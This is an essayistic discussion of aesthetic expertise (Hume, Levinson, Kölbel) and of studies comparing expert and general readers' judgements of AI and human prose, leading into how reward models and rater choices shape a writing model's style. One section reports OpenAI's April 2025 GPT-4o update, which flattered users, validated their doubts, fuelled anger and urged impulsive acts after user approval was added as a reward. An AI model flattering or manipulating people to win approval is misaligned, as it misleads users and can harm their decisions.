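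Kölbel's *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise* offers a theory that would explain this. He proposes that it is correct for a person to call something beautiful if and only if it is disposed to give that person a certain kind of delight under favourable conditions. Conditions are favourable when, for example, she is awake, sober and attentive, and can see or hear the work properly. "Tasty" and "funny" follow similar rules. Joan can still make mistakes on this view, perhaps because she was exhausted when she tried Proust. But if *Swann's Way* wouldn't delight her even under favourable conditions, it is incorrect for her to call it beautiful, even though it is correct for a critic to do so.

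Kölbel thinks there can still be experts, and he distinguishes three ways to be one. Some experts are very reliable about what delights them, but they help Joan only if her taste is like theirs. This explains why nobody consults an expert on whether vanilla ice cream is tastier than chocolate, though we might ask one which of two vanilla ice creams is tastier.

Other experts are good at detecting the features that cause our responses, such as the ingredients of a dish or the composition of a painting. Sancho's kinsmen were experts of this kind, and what they said about the iron and leather was useful to every drinker, whatever his taste in wine.

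Kölbel also describes people whose taste others admire and try to copy, whom he calls models or gurus. In his example, everyone in a society ought to be delighted by Florence, but many people aren't. If they repeat what the admired experts say, they will conform better, but they won't be any more likely to judge correctly for themselves. Kölbel says that real art critics are often a mixture of all three kinds. When one of them praises Schubert, Joan can ask whether he is predicting her enjoyment, pointing out something in the music, or telling her what sort of person to be.

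Kölbel's theory deals awkwardly with Joan's claim, made on the critics' word, that Proust is a great writer. Kölbel accepts that people can legitimately judge beauty from testimony, but he calls a judgement inauthentic if the person isn't disposed to respond that way herself. That sounds harsh, since Joan openly admits that Proust bored her. She seems to be saying something about the book that might be true whatever she feels, and a theory that makes correctness depend on each judge has trouble explaining what that is.

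It is also unclear whether training is one of the favourable conditions. Kölbel says people often need further experience before they can appreciate a work. If two years of practice count as part of favourable conditions, *Swann's Way* may already be beautiful for Joan, although she can't enjoy it yet. If the practice counts as a change in her taste, which is how he usually describes such development, the book isn't beautiful for her now and would become so only if she changed.

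Much of Levinson's question remains unanswered. Ross's advice gives Joan a good reason to care what critics who resemble her prefer, and Kölbel gives her a reason to listen to almost any expert who can show her what is in a work. But Joan has to choose her critics by the taste she already has, so their agreement with her is no guide to whether she should acquire a different taste. If she follows only people who like what she likes, she may also never find out what else she could enjoy, just as Cross's reluctant diner might never move on from the Jell-O.

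Critics who resemble Joan may still help her with this. Suppose the newspaper reviewer whose advice about thrillers she has trusted for years writes that she too found Proust slow for the first two hundred pages, then couldn't stop reading, and that she still takes a thriller on holiday. That would give Joan a better reason to try him again than the joint verdict of all the ideal critics.

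## How expert and general readers judged AI and human writing

So far we have mostly assumed that trained readers prefer different writing from readers like Joan. The wine ratings suggested that training goes with slightly different preferences, but they didn't cover prose. Some of the most detailed evidence about prose comes from research on language models, which are computer programs that generate text. To find out how well these programs write, researchers have shown the same passages to expert readers, who have advanced training in writing, and to general readers, who don't. Nobody told either group which passages a person had written.

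### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had three language models and 28 trained writers compete at imitating 50 well-known authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney. Nearly all the writers had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree at a leading American programme. For each author, three writers each received twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a passage the author had written. Each writer then turned the summary into 200 to 450 words of prose in the author's style, with no time limit and for a fee of $75. This produced 150 passages.

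GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, received the same instructions. In this method, called prompting, the model works only from what the request contains. The researchers also fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works except the passage the copy would have to imitate.

The 28 writers then served as the expert readers, though none judged their own work. The researchers recruited 131 college-educated general readers from Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Readers saw a human passage beside an AI passage based on the same summary and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. Three experts and five general readers judged each pair, and the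 majority decided.

When the models had only been prompted, experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of the pairs they compared for quality, and general readers preferred it in 44.0 percent. After the models were fine-tuned, experts preferred the AI text in 62.2 percent of pairs (56 of 90), and general readers preferred it in 68.9 percent.

General readers' preferences before fine-tuning are less clear. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that these readers consistently preferred AI writing, but they report no clear preference in a chart caption. The caption is closer to the data, since readers chose the AI text in 84 of the 150 pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six if they had no preference. On style, the readers slightly favoured the human imitations.

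In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same task to a larger sample of 516 general readers, about 20 of whom judged each pair. They chose the prompted models' text as better written about 57 percent of the time. With 2,850 judgements, this result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The two papers almost certainly report the same expert judgements. Both have 28 writers, 150 and 90 pairs, three experts for each pair and identical figures for expert agreement, and one expert's explanation appears almost word for word in both. So they provide one set of expert verdicts rather than two that confirm each other. The 131 general readers may also be among the 516, so relying on the larger group is safer than adding the two together.

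### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. After the AI was fine-tuned, experts judged its text better written 57.8 percent of the time. The odds of choosing the AI text were therefore 57.8 to 42.2, or about 1.37, and the odds of choosing the human text were 42.2 to 57.8, or about 0.73. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.87. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that experts preferred the human text.

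The table gives the percentage of judgements that favoured the AI text, with the odds ratio in brackets. The percentages for prompting are averages over the three models. Where the odds ratio is 1.87, experts chose the AI text about 1.4 times as often as the human text, although the ratio may suggest nearly twice as often.

| | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, after prompting | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
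| Better written, after fine-tuning | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Closer in style, after prompting | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Closer in style, after fine-tuning | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

These percentages count individual judgements. They look less dramatic than the votes because majority voting makes a moderate preference look strong. If three experts vote independently, and each has a 73 percent chance of choosing the human text, the human text wins about 82 percent of the time.

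Experts modestly preferred the fine-tuned model's writing, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 64 percent. General readers favoured it more strongly. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, but they compared only 56 pairs against 62, too few to reveal a moderate difference. The difference was clear in a larger sample of general readers.

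The two groups disagreed most about GPT-4o when it had only been prompted. General readers chose its text as better written 62 percent of the time, while experts chose it 19 percent of the time. Experts chose Claude's text 43 percent of the time, which is close enough to half that they may not have had a real preference. So the size of the gap between experts and general readers depends a good deal on what they are reading.

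### How far readers agreed with one another

Hume's standard is a joint verdict, so it matters whether the experts agreed. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Two people who tossed coins to choose between passages, for example, would agree about half the time. If P is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance, kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C). It is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

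On the quality of the prompted texts, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. If chance agreement is 50 percent, two experts would agree about 70 percent of the time and two general readers about 54 percent. After fine-tuning, kappa rose to 0.67 among experts but only to 0.12 among general readers. The experts agreed more even though their choices overall were split more evenly between human and machine, so they must have agreed that the machine had written the better passage in some pairs and the worse one in others.

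General readers could still have a real preference as a group. They leaned towards the AI text on average but disagreed about which AI texts were good, as we might expect if their tastes vary. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the researchers dropped readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or who used AI to write their explanations.

To find good books by asking people like herself, Joan would need someone who shared her particular taste, like the newspaper reviewer she already trusts, and not just someone who also lacked training. One general reader's choice between two passages predicted another's little better than a coin toss.

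### The reasons each group gave

Both groups had to explain each choice in a few sentences. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well, was well organised, or was "easier to follow". When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying why. One general reader complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an American novelist famous for his long sentences.

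Experts wrote more than general readers, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, imagery and sentence rhythm, and objected to passages that explained too much. Experts sometimes picked out the same detail. Two who read imitations of the memoirist Cheryl Strayed both praised a line about an enamel-blue, tulip-shaped pot, and two who read imitations of the French writer Annie Ernaux both disliked one version's heavy explanations of social class.

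Imitations of Tony Tulathimutte, a contemporary American writer, show how expert and general readers could differ. In the passage, a man called Kant comes out as gay by email and is faintly disappointed when everyone takes it well. The prompted GPT-4o compared the weeks that followed to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three experts preferred the human version, and two of them criticized that comparison. The fine-tuned model's version was funnier and full of internet slang. All three experts preferred it to the same human version and liked its strong voice. A general reader who compared those two passages had to reread the machine's version and preferred the human one because it was simpler and clearer.

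In that case, the expert preferred the AI's writing and the general reader preferred the human's. This suggests that the groups disagreed about what they wanted from writing, rather than about human and AI writing as such. General readers often wanted clarity, which the prompted models tended to provide, while experts wanted a distinctive voice, which the models mostly lacked until researchers trained them on an author's books.

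We should be a little careful with these reasons, because asking general readers to justify every choice may have pushed them towards qualities that are easy to name, such as clarity, and widened the gap between them and the experts. In the jam experiment, people who explained their preferences agreed less with experts than people who simply chose. The researchers could have checked for this effect by letting some readers choose without explaining.

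In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what experts count as original. They asked 26 professional writers to judge whether individual phrases in *New Yorker* stories, and in language models' versions of those stories, made sense by themselves, fitted their context, and were original. The researchers counted a phrase as creative only if a writer said yes to all three. Chakrabarty is a co-author, so this isn't fully independent evidence.

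They compared these judgements with how rarely each sequence of words occurs in the text that models learn from, a mechanical measure of novelty. Rarer sequences were more likely to be creative, but writers rejected about 91 percent of the rarest quarter. In one phrase from the model GPT-5, someone says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The writer who judged this unusual phrase thought it didn't fit. But a writer called the line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" creative, although its wording is fairly common.

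In a separate set of texts, language models' ratings of novelty matched expert preferences better than the mechanical measure did. So experts seem to prefer a kind of originality that takes judgement to recognise, which fits the reasons they gave about voice. General readers may also want originality but see it in different places than experts do.

### Whether readers were guessing who wrote what

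Readers can still guess who wrote a text when the author's name is hidden. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which Porter and Machery gave 230 people ten poems, five of them by a language model. Participants rated several qualities of each poem on seven-point scales, then said whether a person or a machine had written it. For every extra point a poem received, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human wrote it. This was true of both human and AI poems, even though the AI poems got higher ratings.

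People may have enjoyed a poem more because they thought a person wrote it, or they may have liked it first and concluded that only a person could have written it. Participants rated each poem before saying who they thought wrote it, but this doesn't settle the question, because they could have guessed as they read, and after the first poem they knew they would be asked. Telling other participants the author's identity in advance changed their ratings by about as much as the gap between poems people believed were human and those they believed were not. Belief quite possibly accounts for much of that gap, but the similar size doesn't prove it.

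Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an online test in which thousands of people judged 50 pictures. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they had chosen it as their favourite. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made picture as their favourite.

The experts may have marked down the prompted models' writing because they recognised it as AI, and fine-tuning may have helped mainly by disguising it. Many of the experts teach, and some said they were used to spotting AI in students' essays. AI-detection software flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the more machine-like the software rated a text, the less often experts chose it. General readers showed no such aversion.

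Or perhaps the features that identified the machine's prose were simply bad writing, which is the explanation Chakrabarty and colleagues favour. They estimated that clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the link between the software's scores and the experts' choices in the prompted texts, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. That supports their view but leaves most of the link unexplained. The experts' complaints about the spaghetti noodle are better evidence, since the comparison would be just as awkward if a person had written it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask experts whether a person or a machine wrote each passage, and check whether those who mistook the machine's prose for a person's still disliked it.

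### How far these experts resemble Hume's judges

The experts have some of the qualities Hume wanted in a critic. They have practised writing for years, and several have won major fellowships or signed contracts with large publishers. Their comments on the blue pot and the over-explained restaurant suggest delicacy, because people working separately noticed the same small details. They also agreed on whether those details made the passage better or worse.

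The 28 experts are weaker on comparison. All lived in the United States and were aged between 25 and 35, and most came from similar programmes. One told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that students arrive having read the same books and that the degree pushes them to write in a particular way. Another compared the sameness of AI prose to the sameness that such programmes encourage. If they are right, some of the experts' agreement may come from shared teaching rather than shared perception of quality. The verdict of a panel that included a retired Nigerian editor and a French critic would be much closer to Hume's joint verdict, which is supposed to hold across ages and countries.

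Hiding the authors' names reduced prejudice only to the extent that experts couldn't guess who wrote what. The task also gave them little chance to use good sense, which for Hume includes seeing whether the parts of a work fit together. A few hundred words can show whether a writer has an ear for sentences, but not whether a plot makes sense or a character develops. Joan complained that Proust was slow, which nobody could discover from a single page.

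Levinson would also want to know whether these experts respond properly to masterworks. We can't tell, because the researchers kept the original authors' passages out of the quality contest, fearing that readers would recognise them or find them online. If the experts couldn't pick Woolf over her imitators, their verdict on the imitators would count for much less. We should probably think of them as skilled young professionals rather than ideal critics, though they are considerably better placed than most people to judge short passages of contemporary prose.

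### What the reversal implies

The experts judged different texts, as far as we can tell by the same standards, so it would be a mistake to say that they changed their minds. They usually found that a model trained on an author's complete works matched her style more closely than an MFA student did, and somewhat more often than not they thought the model had written the better passage. They did not find that it wrote better than Woolf or Rooney themselves. The researchers concede that MFA writers may not be very good mimics. Much of the credit for a successful imitation also belongs to the author whose books the model was trained on.

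The result still counts against the view that trained readers will always recognise and prefer human writing. Twenty-one of the experts discussed their choices in interviews after learning which texts AI had written, and many were shaken. One wondered whether she had been choosing what was easiest to read over what was unusual. Another said that writing matters as a way of seeing and thinking, which people lose when they use AI to write.

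These second thoughts might be rationalisations, since the writers had them only after learning something they disliked. If critics detect a value in the text itself, as the tracking view holds, their earlier verdicts should stand, because the text had not changed. But the author's identity may sometimes be relevant to what a reader is responding to. A description of a mother's death means something different if the death never happened, though the same objection would apply equally to a student who invented the scene to imitate Strayed.

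The results also suggest that writing can become more pleasing to experts without becoming less pleasing to general readers. Experts preferred GPT-4o's writing for quality in 19 percent of judgements when it was prompted and 58 percent when it was fine-tuned. Among general readers, the figure rose from 62 to 70 percent. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuned versions imitated only 30 of the 50 authors.

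The main gap in this evidence for Levinson's question is that it doesn't show anyone's taste changing. The researchers compared people who already had training with people who didn't, so the experts may have had unusual taste before they applied to a writing programme. After two years of classes, the general readers might come to prefer what the experts prefer, or they might still like prose that is easy to follow. The general readers were also college graduates, who may be closer to the experts than many readers are.

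The word "preference" is slightly misleading here, because readers chose the passage they thought was better written, which may not be the one they enjoyed more. Joan could choose the experts' favourite every time and still prefer to read her thriller. To learn whether she would gain anything from acquiring the experts' taste, researchers would have to randomly assign some general readers to a long course, and ask everyone before and after it how much they enjoyed what they read.

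## Whose taste a writing model should be trained on

Companies that build language models have to answer a version of Levinson's question. To make a model write better, they need somebody's judgements of which writing is better, and expert readers often disagree with general readers. A developer's choice affects everyone who uses the model, whereas Joan is deciding only about her own taste.

A developer first trains a model to predict words in a huge collection of text, then trains it to respond in ways that people approve of. According to *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, the style of chat models such as GPT-5 comes almost entirely from this later training. So the people whose approval counts at that stage strongly influence how the model writes.

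### How votes become a style

In the usual method, people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any text a score, and then trains the writing model to produce text that scores higher.

The scores have to predict the choices. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

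1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and if A leads by one point, it is about 73 percent. To fit the reward model, the developer penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text the person chose. The penalty is 0.11 if the model gave that text a 90 percent chance, and 2.30 if it gave it 10 percent.

Suppose output A is a clear, tidy paragraph and output B is a stranger, more distinctive one. Among general readers, 62 percent prefer A, but only 17 percent of experts do. (These numbers are invented, but they are close to what the two groups thought of GPT-4o's prompted prose.) If experts cast 5 percent of the votes, A wins with 0.95 × 62 + 0.05 × 17 = 59.75 percent. If experts cast a share *w* of the votes, A gets 62 − 45*w* percent, so B wins only when *w* is more than 12/45, or about 27 percent.

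A wins if the developer recruits raters from a website where few people have studied writing, even if nobody believes that general readers have better taste. Whoever recruits the raters therefore decides whose taste counts, perhaps without noticing.

Training can also turn a modest majority into a near-monopoly. Developers usually penalise the writing model for drifting too far from its starting point, because otherwise it may find nonsense that happens to score well. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(L/w), where L is A's lead in score and w is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the model at first wrote like A half the time, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1.

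| Experts' share of the votes | Votes for A | A's lead in score | Outputs like A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.75% | 0.40 | 98% |
| 20% | 53% | 0.12 | 77% |
| One third | 47% | −0.12 | 23% |

When experts make up 5 percent of the voters, about 40 percent of all voters prefer B, but the trained model hardly ever writes like B. The reward model also gives A the same lead whether a 60 percent vote for A came from voters who were all nearly indifferent or from two groups with opposite tastes.

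### Whose choices published reward models use

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used votes from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. They collected 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was the newer one. They also corrected for length, because the more popular story was longer in 65 percent of pairs. Without that correction, a reward model learned mostly to choose the longer story.

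Their best reward model picked the more popular story in 78 percent of the test pairs, compared with 73 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model without special training. The results were weaker for machine-written stories. The researchers generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked 46 people to compare the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. People chose the highest-scoring story 57 percent of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41 percent. That gap is small for the best and worst of 64 stories, so much of what the reward model learned from the forum apparently didn't carry over.

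When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they noticed that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. They also cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. A model trained on these votes would probably suit Joan, who likes thrillers, better than someone who likes quiet stories.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, started from the choices of professional screenwriters, who compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories. On a separate set of 500 pairs, a standard reward model agreed with the screenwriters only 54.1 percent of the time. A generative reward model, which writes out an analysis of both stories before choosing, agreed with them 68.3 percent of the time. The researchers then used the generative reward model to train a writing model. People preferred the writing model's stories to those of Google's Gemini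 2.5 Pro in 59.1 percent of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25.4 percent.

Screenwriters are expensive, so Li and colleagues added pairs that no screenwriter had judged, keeping only those on which several language models agreed. This leaves out the hardest pairs to judge, where an expert's opinion would be most useful. In an appendix, they attribute the training preferences more generally to language models, so it is hard to tell how much of the reward model's taste comes from the screenwriters.

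A developer could recruit excellent critics and still not get their taste into the model. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognise the better of two texts when neither contains obvious mistakes. Eleven trained annotators scored texts for creativity, style and emotional force, and the researchers kept 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Standard reward models chose the better text 52.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers conclude that these models have mostly learned to detect errors.

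One generative reward model reached 81.8 percent in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models need to reason before they can judge writing. But two other generative reward models scored between 50 and 63 percent, so the best model's success may have more to do with something particular to that model. The study also doesn't show whether taste is shared across cultures, because the English and Chinese annotators judged different texts. To approximate Hume's joint verdict, both groups would have to judge the same story, at least in translation.

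A more accurate reward model may not train a better writing model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large reference model on the Reddit votes, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and used these to train writing models. At every size, the smaller reward models that reasoned before choosing agreed with the reference more often than those that only gave an answer. But in seven of eight comparisons, the writing model trained with the answer-only version reached a higher peak rating from the reference.

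This result depends on the reference model, since no person judged the stories. That model is answer-only, so it may share quirks with the reward models that did best. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the answer-only side 42 times, nearly an even split. They also found that in one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the answer-only side began with the same line, though a forum reader might well have voted for that line the first time she saw it.

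### Whom the laboratories recruit

Some developers openly look for trained taste. In January 2026 xAI advertised for a tutor in "Style, Taste & Aesthetics" to rank and rewrite answers from its chatbot, Grok. The advertisement, *Model Behavior Tutor* (2026), offered $50 to $70 an hour. Applicants needed "extremely broad and deep reading" and had to recognise "cheap" and "expensive" prose immediately. These requirements are quite close to the practice, comparison and delicacy that Hume required of a good critic. The tutor would also have to eliminate "low-status signaling", which sounds more like Bourdieu's account of taste as a sign of class.

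Another advertisement, xAI's *Writing Specialist*, offered $40 to $125 an hour. Gizmodo's *xAI Wants to Hire Award-Winning Writers* reports that novelists had to meet at least two of five conditions, such as a contract with a major publisher, recognition from a major award, or sales of more than 50,000 copies. The sales condition measures popularity with general readers, so a novelist could qualify partly by appealing to people like Joan.

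Job advertisements show whom a company hopes to hire, but not how much weight it gives their choices. Outsiders often can't even learn which company is hiring, because the postings usually don't name the developer and workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. One of these workers, the screenwriter Robin Palmer, spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots creative writing and compares it to working with a student.

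Writers who agree to do this may also differ from those who refuse. *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study* (Miller, 2026) describes the reaction against thirteen authors who had joined the study. If other writers stay away because they dislike AI or fear a similar reaction, developers will train models on the taste of those willing to help, which may not be typical of experts.

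Sometimes a company offers one person's reaction as evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI has trained a language model specifically for creative writing* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the model by posting one of its stories and saying it was the first AI writing that had really struck him.

### When users approved of flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in tests, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, weighted against each other, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled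 their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that a new version of GPT‑4o behaved slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

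So people can approve of a response when they read it and still be worse off for it. The case is weaker evidence that developers should follow experts, because the testers were designers of model behaviour, not literary critics, and hadn't explicitly identified flattery as the problem. The company had also made several changes at once, so it can't be sure how much the users' ratings contributed.

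A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether a user liked a response's style or its content. If Joan submits her first short story and a model calls it a masterpiece, she may click thumbs-up only because she liked the praise. A reward model trained on that click could still learn to favour warm, enthusiastic prose.

### What the philosophical answers imply for training

If critics matter because they can lead people to richer experiences, developers have a reason to use expert labels only if users can reach those experiences too. A story that experts love may just spoil a user's evening unless it also helps to change her taste, which would probably take something like a year of such stories rather than one. Accomplished critics may not be the best raters for finding stories that change taste. Developers could instead ask people who recently learned to enjoy difficult prose which stories helped them.

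If the enjoyment answer is right, the most relevant rater is Joan, and the GPT-4o case is a good reason not to rely on her first reaction. A developer could ask her the next day how much she had enjoyed a story, or check after a month whether she had reread it or asked for another like it. She applied the same test to her records. The test can still mislead, because people also return to things out of habit. Auden's addiction to detective stories would look like satisfaction in a company's data.

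The appeal to merit is most useful when someone wants a judgement. If Joan asks for a rude limerick for a colleague's leaving card, experts can help the model write a better limerick, but the merits of sonnets are no reason to give her one. If she asks whether her own story is good, she wants to know about its quality, and an answer from a model trained to please her wouldn't help. Expert standards should therefore guide the model's criticism and how it carries out a request, but they don't justify overriding the request.

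Personal attachment is a reason for a model to adapt to each user. Someone who loves long comic digressions would lose something if every draft were written in the style that most people, or most experts, prefer. As with Joan's thrillers, this applies only to styles the user is attached to, and hardly anyone is attached to a particular style of complaint letter.

All four answers assume that the user is also the reader, which is often false. The 51 categories of writing in Ying and colleagues' benchmark include cover letters, apologies and product manuals. When Joan asks for a cover letter, the employer's opinion of it matters most, and we can't learn much about that from her approval or a novelist's.

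### Five training targets

In the case of outputs A and B, a developer could choose among at least five targets.

| Training target | What the model writes | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Almost always B | 62% of general readers get the version they like less |
| User votes | Almost always A | 38% of general readers and 83% of experts get the version they like less, and flattery wins votes |
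| A weighted mixture | Depends on the weights | A small change in the weights can reverse the style, and users can't see them |
| A model for each user | Whichever the user seems likely to prefer | It needs many choices from each user and repeats her present taste |
| A standard the user chooses | Whichever fits the standard she picks | She may not understand the options or may never look at them |

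The mixture produces some paragraphs like A and others like B, rather than a compromise between them. In the earlier calculation, raising the experts' share from a fifth to a third of the votes cut outputs like A from 77 percent to 23 percent. Near the threshold, users would get one style or the other more or less at random, and each time some would get the wrong one.

A model for each user could give everyone the version they prefer, but only if it predicts their preferences well. If 5 percent of users are experts, giving everyone A matches the preferences of 59.75 percent of them. A personal model does better on this pair only if it guesses right more often than that. Other people's votes may not help it much, because general readers agree so little with one another. Fein and colleagues had tens of thousands of pairs for learning a crowd's taste, whereas Joan might rate only fifty before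 she got tired.

### Paternalism, sameness, flattery and stagnation

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. A developer who trains a model on expert labels isn't necessarily being paternalistic, since something has to determine how the model writes when Joan hasn't said what she wants. The training becomes paternalistic if she asks for plain, quick prose and the model keeps giving her what the experts think she ought to enjoy. Switching to another model doesn't help her much if its developer made the same choice.

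Expert labels could also make prose more uniform, particularly if the experts all attended similar programmes. But the stories that began with the same line came from a model trained on Reddit votes through several intermediate steps. Training hard enough on any single score can produce this sameness, because it repeatedly rewards whatever scores best. Developers could reduce it by using several reward models or training less aggressively, whoever the raters are.

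A model that learns only from Joan's own approval avoids paternalism, and different users would get different prose. However, it could flatter each user as GPT-4o did, and nothing in its training would reward it for showing her a style she doesn't already like. Flattery seems to me the more serious fault. Joan may miss something she would have enjoyed if she keeps reading thrillers in a familiar style, but she loses time and hope if she sends a weak manuscript to forty literary agents because a model praised it.

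Letting users choose the standard seems the best starting point, provided developers have experts in each style choose its training examples. Joan could ask for plain prose, and the model would have learned it from examples chosen by people who write it very well. The model could occasionally add a second version in a style she hadn't requested, labeled as such. Reading an extra paragraph would take her a minute, far less than the 20 hours it took to give Schubert a fair trial.

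In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described a similar plan to let people choose among several personalities, saying that one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. But many people never open the settings, so a developer still has to choose between A and B when setting the default for them.

### Whether language models could be Hume's critics

Developers already use language models for much of the rating because they are faster and cheaper than screenwriters. *The Algorithmic Eye*, an online essay, proposes that language models may be the closest thing so far to Hume's true critics. They have taken in far more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, which gives them the practice and comparison Hume requires. They have no friends or rivals among authors, so they should be freer from prejudice. They can also detect subtle patterns of diction and rhythm, which the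 essay counts as delicacy. The essay lists good sense among Hume's five traits but never argues that language models have it.

The evidence for delicacy is mixed. Ying and colleagues tested 14 language models that had no special training, and on average they chose the better text 53.9 percent of the time. The best reached 68.7 percent in English. The models were from 2025, and later ones may do considerably better.

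It is also doubtful that a language model is free from prejudice, since its choice can depend on which text comes first. Li and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the screenwriters' pairs in both orders. It chose the screenwriters' favourite both times in only about 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs, roughly a third. Coin tosses would have done so in a quarter. Playing order also affected the human judges at the Queen Elisabeth competition, but it would be odd to call a critic who is swayed by order unusually impartial.

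The main objection the essay raises to its own view is that language models don't feel anything. It replies that the models have learned from the results of human feeling, such as which poems people quote and which novels they praise. This is a fairly good reply on a tracking view, since a thermometer can measure heat without feeling hot. It works less well on a constitutive view, because something that feels no pleasure can only predict the responses that are supposed to make a work good. Mill's condition that a competent judge must be able to enjoy both options would also exclude language models.

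Levinson's method of finding critics also fails for language models. A model has absorbed centuries of praise for *Hamlet*, so its praise is no evidence of discernment, and removing Shakespeare's name won't help if it can recognise the text. We would have to test it on unpublished writing, which hasn't passed the test of time. We could then only compare the model's verdicts with those of human experts, so its authority would depend on theirs.

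Hume wanted a joint verdict partly because any one critic has blind spots. Language models that learned from much the same text may share blind spots, so agreement among five of them may be worth little more than the opinion of one. If developers train new models on that agreement, as Li and colleagues partly did, a fashion could last long after people stop enjoying it. Hume relied on later generations and foreign readers to correct this kind of mistake, but they can do so only if someone asks for their judgment.

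*The Algorithmic Eye* concludes that it would be foolish either to entrust judgement to machines or to ignore what they detect. Joan could use a language model without treating it as an authority. She might ask why people admire a certain page of *Swann's Way* and be told that a remark made there returns two hundred pages later. She can then look for the remark herself and find out whether the model made it up.
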